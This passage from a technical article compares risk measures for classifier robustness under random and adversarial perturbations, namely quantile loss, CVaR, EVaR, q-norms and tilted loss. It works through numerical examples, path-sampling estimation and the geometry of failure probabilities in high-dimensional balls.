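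That difference matters if a downstream system uses the network's confidence, for example to hand uncertain cases to a person. It matters little if only the label counts, and CVaR of the cross-entropy then has a further drawback. Dividing all logits by two leaves every label unchanged but shrinks large losses. In the example, the losses of 0.1, 1 and 10 become about 0.28, 0.84 and 5.01. CVaR at ρ = 0.01 falls from 1.9 to 1.25, while the quantile loss at ρ = 0.05 rises from 0.1 to 0.28. A network can therefore look better on one measure and worse on another even though its decisions are the same.

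A lower CVaR therefore does not by itself show that a classifier makes fewer or rarer mistakes than another. Robey and colleagues used CVaR of the loss as a test metric on three image datasets, alongside ProbAcc, which depends only on labels. CVaR of the 0-1 loss also has the advantage of depending only on labels, and it still assigns partial blame.

### CVaR as a limit on reweighting

There is a second way to arrive at the same number. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the perturbations, but allow no perturbation to become more than 1/ρ times as likely as it is under μ. CVaR is the highest mean loss the adversary can reach:

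$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(x)=\max_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]:\ \frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\le\frac1\rho\Big\}$$

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) applies this dual form to the losses of different training examples, but it also holds for perturbations of one input. At ρ = 0.05, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 20. In the running example, it raises the probability of the loss of 10 from 0.001 to 0.02 and that of the loss of 1 from 0.01 to 0.2, leaving 0.78 for the harmless perturbations. The mean loss is then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.078 = 0.478, the same as before.

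ρ is the share of perturbations we average over, but it also determines how much the real noise can differ from the test noise while CVaR still bounds the real mean loss. Suppose a tester uses uniform noise because the true noise of a sensor is unknown. If no perturbation is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the test, the real mean loss at that input cannot exceed CVaR at ρ = 0.05. A quantile does not give this bound. In the example, the quantile loss at ρ = 0.05 is 0.1, while the real mean could be as high as 0.478.

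The guarantee does not cover perturbations that μ never produces. Multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero, so if the tester samples only changes in brightness, no choice of ρ shows what happens when the image is blurred. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, weakens the dependence on μ differently, by fixing only the mean and covariance of the input and considering the worst CVaR over all distributions that share them. The resulting safety conditions form a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve.

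### What a sample reveals about the tail

To estimate CVaR, a tester draws M perturbations, sorts their losses and averages the largest ρM. With M = 100 and ρ = 0.01, ρM is 1, so the estimate is the highest loss in the sample.

In the running example, where the true value is 1.9, the estimate would be 0.1 in about 33% of trials, because no failure turns up. It would be 1 in about 57% of trials and 10 in the remaining 10%. None of these estimates is close to 1.9, and their average, about 1.56, is too low. Averaging over thousands of test images reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the downward bias.

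Curi and colleagues bound the estimation error for losses between 0 and 1. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a tail ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee. They also point out that in training with small random batches, only a share ρ of the samples contributes a gradient, which is then multiplied by 1/ρ. They blame the resulting variance for the failure of standard CVaR training on deep networks.

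### Entropic value at risk

Ahmadi-Javid introduced a smoother and more cautious relative of CVaR in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, starts from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss through the mean of its exponential. For any t > 0,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\ell\ge u\big]\;\le\;e^{-tu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\ell}\big].$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to ρ and solving for u gives a threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. Every t yields such a threshold, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

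$$\text{EVaR}_\rho(x)=\inf_{t>0}\,\frac1t\Big(\ln\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[e^{t\,\ell(x+\delta,y)}\big]-\ln\rho\Big)$$

EVaR also has a dual form, which Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, write out. It is the highest mean loss over all distributions ν whose relative entropy from μ, the average of ln(dν/dμ) under ν, is at most ln(1/ρ). A distribution that nowhere exceeds μ by more than a factor of 1/ρ satisfies this automatically, since the average of a logarithm cannot exceed its upper limit. The EVaR adversary can therefore do everything the CVaR adversary can, and more. This proves the ordering

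$$Q_\rho(x)\;\le\;\text{CVaR}_\rho(x)\;\le\;\text{EVaR}_\rho(x).$$

The gap can be very large. In the running example the three measures take these values:

| ρ | Quantile loss | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.478 | 5.39 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.9 | 7.51 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

At ρ = 0.05, EVaR is more than eleven times as high as CVaR. EVaR limits only the average logarithm of the factor by which its adversary changes probabilities, so the adversary can make one rare region far more likely. It raises the probability of the loss of 10 from 0.001 to about 0.53, a factor of 530, while the CVaR adversary can raise it by a factor of at most 20. Ahmadi-Javid's abstract describes EVaR as the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR that Chernoff's inequality can provide. Some later papers shorten this to "the tightest upper bound", which is wrong for VaR, because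 CVaR is also an upper bound on VaR and is always at least as close.

EVaR, like CVaR, ignores outcomes with probability zero. When Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss of such an outcome from 50 to 1,000, EVaR did not change. They therefore replace relative entropy with a transport distance, which can account for these outcomes.

*PRASS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought EVaR into robustness research as a training objective. For each image, the method searches for a harmful distribution of perturbations, then adjusts the network to lower the EVaR of the loss under that distribution. It searches over Gaussian distributions, changing their parameters by gradient ascent. A search over all distributions on the perturbation set would put all the probability on the single worst perturbation, and the objective would be ordinary adversarial training. The choice of Gaussians therefore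 determines how far PRASS stays from the worst case. Because PRASS searches for the distribution, it does not estimate risk under a fixed μ.

The PRASS paper argues for EVaR over the quantile and CVaR because EVaR uses the entire loss distribution, while the other two concentrate on the tail. This is formally true, but the exponential in EVaR weights the samples very unequally. In the example at ρ = 0.05, about 53% of the weight falls on the one perturbation in a thousand with a loss of 10, 46% on the harmless ones and less than 1% on those with a loss of 1. A sample of 200 perturbations, the number the paper uses for its accuracy tests, would miss the loss of 10 in about 82% of trials, and the EVaR estimate would then be at most 1.

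### Which tail does the subscript mean?

Papers define the subscript of CVaR differently, and the 2022 paper by Robey and colleagues is easy to misread on this point. Its tolerance ρ is the share of perturbations, those with the highest losses, that the quantile ignores, but the subscript of its CVaR is the share, those with the lowest losses, that the average leaves out. The upper bound on the ρ-quantile loss is therefore CVaR with the subscript 1 − ρ, and the "CVaR 0.95" in its plots is the mean of the worst 5%. A reader who computes its "CVaR 0.05" to get the mean of the worst 5% will instead get the mean of the worst 95%, which is 0.12 rather than 0.478 in the running example.

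One sentence in the paper also mixes up the two directions by equating the ρ-quantile loss with the inverse of the cumulative distribution function at ρ. By the paper's definition, it is the inverse at 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.01 in the example, the sentence's formula gives 0.1 and the definition gives 1.

| Work | Subscript | Subscript for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | share left out (β) | 0.95 |
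| Robey and colleagues | share left out (1 − ρ) | 0.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues (PRBench) | share left out (1 − ρ) | 0.95 |
| Curi and colleagues | share averaged (α) | 0.05 |
| Bungert and colleagues | share averaged (p) | 0.05 |

PRASS doesn't fit into the table because it uses both conventions. It defines EVaR at level γ with a division by γ, but its training objective has the subscript 1 − γ. Taken literally, that subscript would make the tail 99% at γ = 0.01, and EVaR in the running example would be 0.19 instead of 7.51. The intended tail size is presumably γ, because PRASS also states that its objective approaches the essential supremum as γ goes to zero, which is true only under that reading.

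### Why a tolerance of one half does not give the average

Robey and colleagues want their measure to run from the worst case to the average as ρ grows. At ρ = 1/2, the quantile loss is the median of the loss, which can differ from the mean even when the perturbation distribution μ is symmetric, because a symmetric μ does not make the distribution of losses symmetric. Their claim that the quantile objective at ρ = 1/2 is the noise-averaged risk when μ is symmetric, since its mean and median then coincide, therefore does not hold in general.

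The mean and median of the loss can differ even for a single input value with uniform noise δ between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is δ², which is lowest at the original input and rises equally on both sides. Its mean is 1/3, but its median is 1/4, because half of the perturbations lie between −1/2 and 1/2, where the loss is below 1/4. The median can also miss failures. If the classifier instead gives a wrong label whenever δ > 1/2, the mean 0-1 loss is 0.25 but the median is 0, so a network that fails on a quarter of perturbations gets a perfect median score.

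The claim holds when the loss is a linear function of the perturbation, such as 2 + δ, because the losses are then symmetric around their mean. But neural network losses are rarely linear over a whole neighborhood.

For a linear decision boundary and the 0-1 loss, the quantile objective at ρ = 1/2 equals the clean error rate, not the average loss over perturbations. If x lies on the correct side of the boundary, more than half of a uniform ball around it does too. The failure probability therefore exceeds 1/2 exactly when the classifier mislabels x itself. This is consistent with another result in the same paper, that for two classes with Gaussian data, the best linear classifier at ρ = 1/2 is also the best on clean data.

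Robey and colleagues acknowledge that, for general distributions, their objective does not approach the average loss as ρ approaches 1. They consider this unimportant because they care about values of ρ near zero. At ρ = 1 the quantile is the smallest loss in the neighborhood, so they define the objective there to be the average. CVaR needs no such exception, because at ρ = 1 it averages over every perturbation and so equals the noise-averaged loss for any μ.

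## How does a q-norm of the loss interpolate between average and maximum?

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, and the tester decides where the tail begins. Rice and colleagues do without a cut-off. They raise the loss of every perturbation to a power q, average over the sampling distribution μ and take the q-th root:

$$N_q(x)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

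This is the q-norm of the loss at x, and its mean over the test set is the classifier's score. The power makes high losses count for more, and the root brings the result back to the units of the loss. In the running example at q = 2, the average of the squared losses is 0.989 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.120, and its square root is 0.35. The loss of 10 soon dominates as q grows:

| q | q-norm | Share of the average that comes from the loss of 10 |
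|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 83% |
| 10 | 5.0 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | over 99.9% |

Rice and colleagues stress that the q-norm is unrelated to the norm that limits the size of a perturbation, though the two are easy to confuse. The ℓ∞ norm in "ℓ∞ ball" is computed over the pixels of one perturbation and determines whether that perturbation belongs to Δ. The q-norm is computed over all the perturbations in Δ and combines their losses. In their main tests, Rice and colleagues keep the ℓ∞ ball fixed and vary q from 1 to 1,000.

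### The two limits

At q = 1 the formula is the noise-averaged loss, because losses are never negative. For the other end, let M be the essential supremum of the loss around x, and let a be any positive number below M. Then

$$a\cdot\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)>a\big]^{1/q}\;\le\;N_q(x)\;\le\;M.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because an average of numbers no larger than M^q cannot exceed M^q. The left-hand inequality holds because perturbations with a loss above a contribute at least a^q times their probability to the average. That probability is positive, since a is below the essential supremum, and the q-th root of any fixed positive number approaches 1 as q grows. The limit is therefore at least a for every a below M, and since it cannot exceed M, it equals M. Between the average and the maximum, the q-norm never decreases as q grows, by Jensen's inequality.

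Robey and colleagues point out that this limit is strictly the essential supremum, not the maximum. The two agree when the loss is continuous and μ gives positive probability to every small region of Δ. They can differ for the 0-1 loss if a classifier errs only on a set of probability zero.

The left-hand inequality also shows how slowly the q-norm can approach the maximum. If losses close to the maximum M fill a region of probability π and all other losses are negligible, the q-norm is about M × π^(1/q), which is half the maximum when q = log₂(1/π). For π = 0.001, this gives q ≈ 10, as in the table.

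For images, π can be far smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so under uniform noise, a box half as wide as the perturbation ball in every dimension has a probability of 2^(−3072). If the high losses filled such a box, the q-norm would be about 12% of the maximum at q = 1,000 and would reach half the maximum only at q = 3,072. A q large enough to approximate the maximum for a few sensor readings can therefore be far too small for an image.

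### The tilted loss

A close relative uses an exponential instead of a power. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, apply it to the losses of different training examples. Robey and colleagues write it for the perturbations of one input:

$$L_t(x)=\frac1t\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[e^{t\,\ell(x+\delta,y)}\big]$$

This is the tilted loss, with tilt t > 0. It approaches the average loss as t goes to zero and the essential supremum as t goes to infinity. At t = 1 the average exponential in the running example is 0.989 × e^0.1 + 0.01 × e + 0.001 × e^10 = 23.15, so the tilted loss is its logarithm, 3.14. The tilted loss is 0.126 at t = 0.1 and 9.31 at t = 10.

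For small t, the tilted loss is roughly the mean loss plus t/2 times its variance. *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Li, Zhou and Bilmes, 2024) proves this for random changes to a network's weights, and the same expansion holds for changes to its input. The variance in the example is 0.106, so the approximation gives 0.124 at t = 0.1, close to the correct 0.126. At t = 1 it gives 0.17 instead of 3.14, because a rare loss of 10 affects the exponential far more than it affects the variance.

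Because ℓ^q = e^(q log ℓ), the logarithm of the q-norm of ℓ equals the tilted value of log ℓ at t = q. Any general result about tilted losses therefore also holds for q-norms on a logarithmic scale.

### Why random sampling misses high losses

The obvious way to estimate a q-norm is to replace the expectation with an average over M random perturbations. This works well at q = 1 but is less reliable at q = 10. In the running example, the true value at q = 10 is 5.0. With M = 500, the sample misses the loss of 10 in 61% of trials, and the estimate is then about 0.63, too low by a factor of eight. If the loss of 10 turns up once, the estimate is 5.4.

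The estimate is also too low on average, again by Jensen's inequality, and it can never exceed the highest loss in the sample. When q is very large, the estimate is close to that highest loss.

Let ν_q be the distribution obtained by reweighting the perturbation distribution μ in proportion to the loss to the power q. The q-norm depends mostly on perturbations typical of ν_q, but the tester draws from μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions, about exp(D) samples from μ are necessary and sufficient to estimate the q-norm accurately, where D is the relative entropy of ν_q from μ. For the running example, the formula gives about 1.5 samples at q = 1, 266 at q = 2 and 1,000 at q = 10.

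For the box with half the width of the ball, it would give 2^3072 samples, a 925-digit number. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and derives from it an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. By that bound, halving the error term takes sixteen times as many samples.

### Path sampling

Rice and colleagues get around this by sampling from distributions that already favor high losses. The difficulty is to recover the q-norm from such samples, since their plain average would be too high. The solution is to treat the expectation as a normalizing constant, the number by which an unnormalized density must be divided to integrate to one. For an exponent t between 0 and q, define

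$$z(t)=\int \ell(x+\delta,y)^t\,\mu(\delta)\,d\delta,\qquad p_t(\delta)=\frac{\ell(x+\delta,y)^t\,\mu(\delta)}{z(t)}.$$

Here t is an exponent on the loss, like q, and plays a different role from the tilt. The q-norm is z(q)^(1/q). At t = 0 every perturbation keeps its original probability, so p₀ = μ and z(0) = 1. As t grows, p_t gives more probability to perturbations with high losses.

The derivative of ℓ^t with respect to t is ℓ^t log ℓ. Differentiating the logarithm of z therefore gives

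$$\frac{d}{dt}\log z(t)=\frac{1}{z(t)}\int \ell^t\log\ell\;\mu(\delta)\,d\delta=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log\ell(x+\delta,y)\big].$$

The unknown constant z(t) has disappeared into the definition of p_t, and what remains is an ordinary average of log-losses. Integrating from 0 to q, using log z(0) = 0 and dividing by q gives

$$\log N_q(x)=\frac1q\int_0^q\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]\,dt.$$

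The right-hand side is the average log-loss when t is itself drawn uniformly between 0 and q. To estimate it, take m evenly spaced exponents from 0 to q, draw one perturbation δ_i from each p_t and average the logarithms. Exponentiating that average turns it into a geometric mean:

$$\hat N_q(x)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\ell(x+\delta_i,y)\Big)^{1/m}$$

Statisticians call this method path sampling, after the path of distributions from μ to the target. Multilevel splitting, which estimates very small failure probabilities, also approaches a rare region in stages.

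In the running example, nearly every draw at t = 0 has a loss of 0.1. At t = 2, 83% of draws have a loss of 10, and from t = 3 on about 99% do. For q = 10, the draws at low exponents pull the geometric mean down from 10 toward the true value of 5.0. Using the exact average log-loss at each of the eleven exponents 0, 1, …, 10 gives 4.3, and using 101 exponents gives 4.9.

The spacing of the exponents matters because p_t can change abruptly. For q = 2, using only the exponents 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.47, well above the correct 0.35. The derivation also requires every loss to be positive. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds one sampled loss to zero, the whole product is zero, so an implementation has to set a small positive minimum for the losses.

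### Drawing perturbations with high losses

We can't sample from p_t directly, but Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw approximate samples without the value of z(t). They move randomly from one perturbation to the next, following a rule that makes the long-run frequencies of the perturbations match p_t. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats δ as the position of a particle and gives it a momentum v. For uniform μ, the particle's potential energy is −t log ℓ(x + δ, y), which is lowest where the loss is highest.

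Each round starts by drawing v from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The sampler then repeats three updates L times, with step size α:

$$v\leftarrow v+\tfrac{\alpha t}{2}\nabla_\delta\log\ell,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta+\tfrac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\tfrac{\alpha t}{2}\nabla_\delta\log\ell$$

If a color value leaves the ball, the sampler reflects it off the boundary and reverses that component of the momentum. At the end of the round, it accepts the new position with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the increase in total energy since the start of the round, and otherwise returns to the old position. This test corrects for the error of moving in finite steps.

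At t = 0 the gradient has no effect and the particle drifts randomly through the ball. As t rises, the gradient pulls it toward high losses, much as in a PGD attack with added noise. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the sampler gradually reaches regions that random draws would not find. For changes without a usable gradient, such as rotations and crops, Rice and colleagues replace this sampler with a random walk.

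The method takes a lot of computation, because m exponents with L steps each require about m × L gradient computations per image. Li, Zhou and Bilmes judged even one full Hamiltonian sample too slow for training, so they instead take one gradient step from a random starting point and always accept the result. With this shortcut, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to converge to the true value.

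### The 2021 measurements

Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03. One had ordinary training, one trained on randomly perturbed images and one had adversarial training. The path sampler used 50 exponents with ten steps each, plain sampling used 500 perturbations, and the PGD attack used 50 steps from each of ten starting points. The path-sampling estimates, averaged over test images, were:

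| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 (0.453 against 0.733) but a higher one at q = 10 (0.841 against 0.734). Their ranking reverses at a fairly small exponent, long before the q-norm is close to the attack loss. The noise-trained network still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 10, but no longer does by q = 100.

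The adversarially trained network's loss barely changes with q because it is almost the same throughout the neighborhood. The loss is also high, since a cross-entropy of 0.733 corresponds to a probability of 48% for the correct label. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident on typical perturbations but greatly reduces its loss on the worst ones.

Plain sampling agrees with path sampling at q = 1, but its estimates rise much less as q increases. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, it gives 1.216 instead of 4.991. It still shows the first reversal in ranking, with 0.787 for the ordinary network and 0.734 for the adversarially trained one at q = 10. It does not show the second, because even at q = 1,000 it gives 0.756 for the noise-trained network and 0.761 for the adversarially trained one. A tester who relied on plain sampling would therefore conclude that noise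 training was at least as good as adversarial training at every exponent.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network already has a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one at q = 1 (0.039 against 0.043), and their ranking never flips. The noise-trained network has the lowest loss at q = 1 (0.032) but falls behind at q = 10 (0.088 against 0.048). Whether a ranking flips, and at which q, therefore depends on the dataset and the networks.

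Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. This is reasonable for comparing path sampling with plain sampling, whose estimates are too low on average. But path sampling can also overestimate, as the coarse grid for q = 2 showed, although its estimate never exceeds the true maximum because it cannot exceed the highest loss sampled. The estimate could also be too low if the sampler lags behind the changing distribution, which is a real possibility with only 50 rounds to get from t = 0 to t = 1,000. The values at q = 1,000 are probably better read as evidence of order than as precise measurements.

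### What does a value of q mean?

Robey and colleagues object that q and t have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes them hard to choose or interpret. A tolerance of ρ = 0.01 means that 1% of perturbations may fail, but q = 10 has no comparable interpretation. In their experiments, they chose q from 10, 100 and 1,000 by cross-validation, and the CIFAR-10 network trained on the resulting q-norm was only 3.24% accurate under PGD. However, they also chose ρ by cross-validation, even though it is easier to interpret.

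In *On Tilted Losses*, Li and colleagues set out several connections that give the tilted loss a meaning. One is a form of reweighting:

$$L_t(x)=\max_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]-\frac1t\,D(\nu\,\|\,\mu)\Big\}$$

An adversary may replace μ with any distribution ν but incurs a penalty that grows with the relative entropy D between them and is smaller for larger t. At t = 1 in the running example, the adversary raises the probability of the loss of 10 from 0.001 to 0.95. This brings the mean loss to 9.52, and subtracting the penalty of 6.38 gives a tilted loss of 3.14.

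The tilted loss also appears in the formula for EVaR, which adds ln(1/ρ)/t to it and minimizes over t. The tolerance ρ therefore determines the tilt t, and in the running example ρ = 0.05 gives t ≈ 0.7. This gives t an interpretation for one input, but the same ρ generally gives a different t for another input, so a single tilt for a whole test set does not correspond to a single ρ.

The q-norm has a similar interpretation as a limit on rare losses. Applying Markov's inequality to ℓ^q gives, for any threshold a > 0,

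$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\ge a\big]\;\le\;\Big(\frac{N_q(x)}{a}\Big)^q.$$

In the running example, q = 10 and a = 10 give (5.01/10)^10 = 0.001, which is exactly the probability of a loss of 10. The bound is much looser for the failure probability. At the two-class threshold of 0.69, it gives 0.17 for q = 1, 0.25 for q = 2 and a useless value above 1 for q = 10, while the true value is 0.011. A small q-norm with a large q therefore limits how often extreme losses occur but barely constrains how often ordinary mistakes do.

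For images, the bound also becomes very sensitive to small errors in the q-norm. If an input had a q-norm of 4.991 at q = 1,000, at most one perturbation in 10^259 could have a loss of 9.07 or more, which is half the attack loss of the ordinary network. If the q-norm were estimated as 6 instead, the bound would be about one in 10^179.

Changing the scale of the loss affects the two measures differently. Doubling every loss doubles every q-norm, so comparisons between networks stay the same. The tilted loss doesn't scale in proportion, because t multiplies the loss inside the exponential, so a value of t is meaningless without the unit of the loss. If a tester measures cross-entropy in bits instead of natural units, the tilted loss at t = 1 in the running example becomes 7.52 bits, which is 5.21 natural units, whereas measuring in natural units from the start gives 3.14.

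Halving the logits changes no label, but it affects the q-norm as it does CVaR. In the running example, the q-norm rises from 0.119 to 0.29 at q = 1 and falls from 5.0 to 2.5 at q = 10. Two networks that make identical decisions can therefore rank in opposite orders at q = 1 and q = 10. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks also changed order on CIFAR-10, but that reversal shows only that their losses differ. Accuracy under attack is needed to show that their decisions differ too, and Robey and colleagues' PGD accuracies show this for networks trained in these two ways.

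A tester could remove the dependence on confidence by using the 0-1 loss. The average of its q-th power is the failure probability p(x), so the q-norm at an input x is p(x)^(1/q). At q = 10, an input that fails on 1% of perturbations scores 0.63, and one that fails on one in a million scores 0.25. A larger q gives rare failures more weight, so q has a fairly clear meaning. However, the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to follow, so the tester would again have to search for rare failures at random.

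## How does each measure move from noise accuracy to adversarial accuracy?

The mean, the quantile, CVaR and the q-norm combine the losses around an input in different ways. Under the 0-1 loss, however, those losses are only zeros and ones, and the share of ones is the failure probability p(x). Every measure is then a function of p(x) alone. Bungert and colleagues call this function Ψ, and the score of a classifier on n test inputs becomes

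$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Psi\big(p(x_i)\big).$$

A lower score is better, and one minus the score is an accuracy. Setting Ψ(p) = p gives noise accuracy. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) also study losses of this form and describe p(x) as the success rate of a "lazy adversary", who draws one perturbation at random instead of searching for the worst. Setting Ψ to 1 whenever p is positive gives adversarial accuracy. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) describe adversarial robustness this way, and object that it treats an input with 1% of its neighbors misclassified the same as one with 99%.

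The table gives Ψ for each measure and its value for three failure probabilities.

| Measure | Ψ(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | p = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.001 | 1 if p > ρ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.001 | min(1, p/ρ) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | ln(1 + p(eᵗ − 1))/t | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| EVaR, ρ = 0.001 | no simple formula | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
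| q-norm, q = 10 | p^(1/q) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| q-norm, q = 100 | p^(1/q) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Essential supremum | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quantile is unaffected by failures rarer than ρ. For these failures, CVaR is proportional to the failure probability p, as the mean is, but a thousand times larger. The tilted loss also becomes proportional to p once p is far below e⁻ᵗ. Only the q-norm and EVaR respond strongly to very rare failures. When p falls by a factor of a million, from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸, the q-norm at q = 10 falls only by a factor of four.

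Every Ψ in the table except the quantile's is concave, so it never gets steeper as p grows. For a given average failure probability, a concave Ψ gives the worst score when the failures are spread evenly over the inputs. Model A from the earlier comparison fails on 1% of perturbations at every input, while model B concentrates its failures on 1% of inputs, so only the quantile can rank A above B. Bungert and colleagues note that CVaR's Ψ is the smallest concave function that lies above the quantile's step.

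### A flat boundary in a high-dimensional ball

How small is p(x) when an adversarial example exists? The simplest case to calculate is an ℓ2 ball, which contains all changes of Euclidean length at most ε, with uniform noise and a flat decision boundary at distance m from x. An attacker needs a change of length just over m, perpendicular to the boundary. A random change causes an error only if it lands in the spherical cap, the part of the ball beyond the boundary. The failure probability is the cap's share of the volume:

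$$p=\frac{\int_{m/\varepsilon}^{1}(1-s^2)^{(d-1)/2}\,ds}{\int_{-1}^{1}(1-s^2)^{(d-1)/2}\,ds}$$

Here s is the position along the perpendicular, as a fraction of ε. The slice of the ball at s is a (d − 1)-dimensional ball with radius proportional to √(1 − s²), which gives the integrand.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 color values. In that many dimensions, the outermost 0.26% of a ball's radius contains all but about one part in 3,000 of its volume. A random perturbation from a ball of radius ε therefore has a length of almost exactly ε, but that length is spread across all the dimensions. It typically moves the image only about ε/√3072, or 0.018ε, toward or away from the boundary, while an attacker can move the image the full ε toward it.

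| Distance m to the boundary | Failure probability p | q at which the q-norm reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01ε | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 0.042ε | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 0.1ε | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 |
| 0.2ε | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 95 |
| 0.5ε | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 644 |
| 0.9ε | 5 × 10⁻¹¹¹¹ | 3,688 |

A tolerance can therefore be converted into a distance. Let v_ρ be the distance at which the cap has volume share ρ. Robey and colleagues show that for a fixed ρ between 0 and ½ and a large d,

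$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho),$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ, which is 2.33 for ρ = 0.01. With a flat boundary, an input passes the test p(x) ≤ ρ exactly when the boundary is at least v_ρ away. Probabilistic robustness at radius ε and ρ = 0.01 is then the same property as adversarial robustness at radius 0.042ε.

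A stricter tolerance helps little, since the distance is only 0.108ε at ρ = 10⁻⁹ and 0.137ε at ρ = 10⁻¹⁴, the limit per image derived earlier from the aviation standard. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to √d. In this example, the factor is about 24 at ρ = 0.01.

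Most CIFAR-10 tests use an ℓ∞ ball, where the result also depends on how many color values the classifier relies on. If the boundary gives all 3,072 values equal weight, ρ = 0.01 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.024ε. If the boundary depends on a single value, p is (1 − m/ε)/2, and ρ = 0.01 corresponds to 0.98ε. Random noise easily reaches that boundary because the noise in one color value is often close to ε. The gap between random and worst-case noise is large only when crossing the boundary requires small changes to many color values.

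To compare the measures in the ℓ2 ball, suppose that the correctly classified inputs within ε of a flat boundary are spread evenly over distances from 0 to ε. An attacker can make the classifier fail on all of them. Averaging Ψ(p) over these distances shows how much of this error each measure counts:

| Measure | Share of the adversarial error counted |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.7% |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 4.2% |
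| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 4.8% |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 6.0% |
| q-norm, q = 100 | 21% |
| Essential supremum | 100% |

These shares also apply to smooth curved boundaries when ε is small. Bungert and colleagues prove that, in this limit, each measure adds to the clean error a penalty proportional to the size of the decision boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it. With uniform noise, these penalties differ only by a constant factor, which is the share in the table. The quantile's penalty falls to zero at ρ = ½.

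### How well does the flat boundary describe real networks?

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a simple upper bound for the flat case, p ≤ ½(1 − m²/ε²)^(d/2). When m = 0.5ε, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³, about forty times the exact value.

They also tested trained networks. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network for each pair of classes, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Around each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball several times as large as the successful attack. The figures are medians over pairs of classes:

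| Radius of the ball, relative to the attack | Images misclassified at least once in 2,000 draws |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

Random noise misses most of the adversarial examples, but not nearly as often as the formula predicts. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, even the largest ball would produce an error in only about one in 36,000 sets of 2,000 draws. Either the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary, or the boundary curves toward the image.

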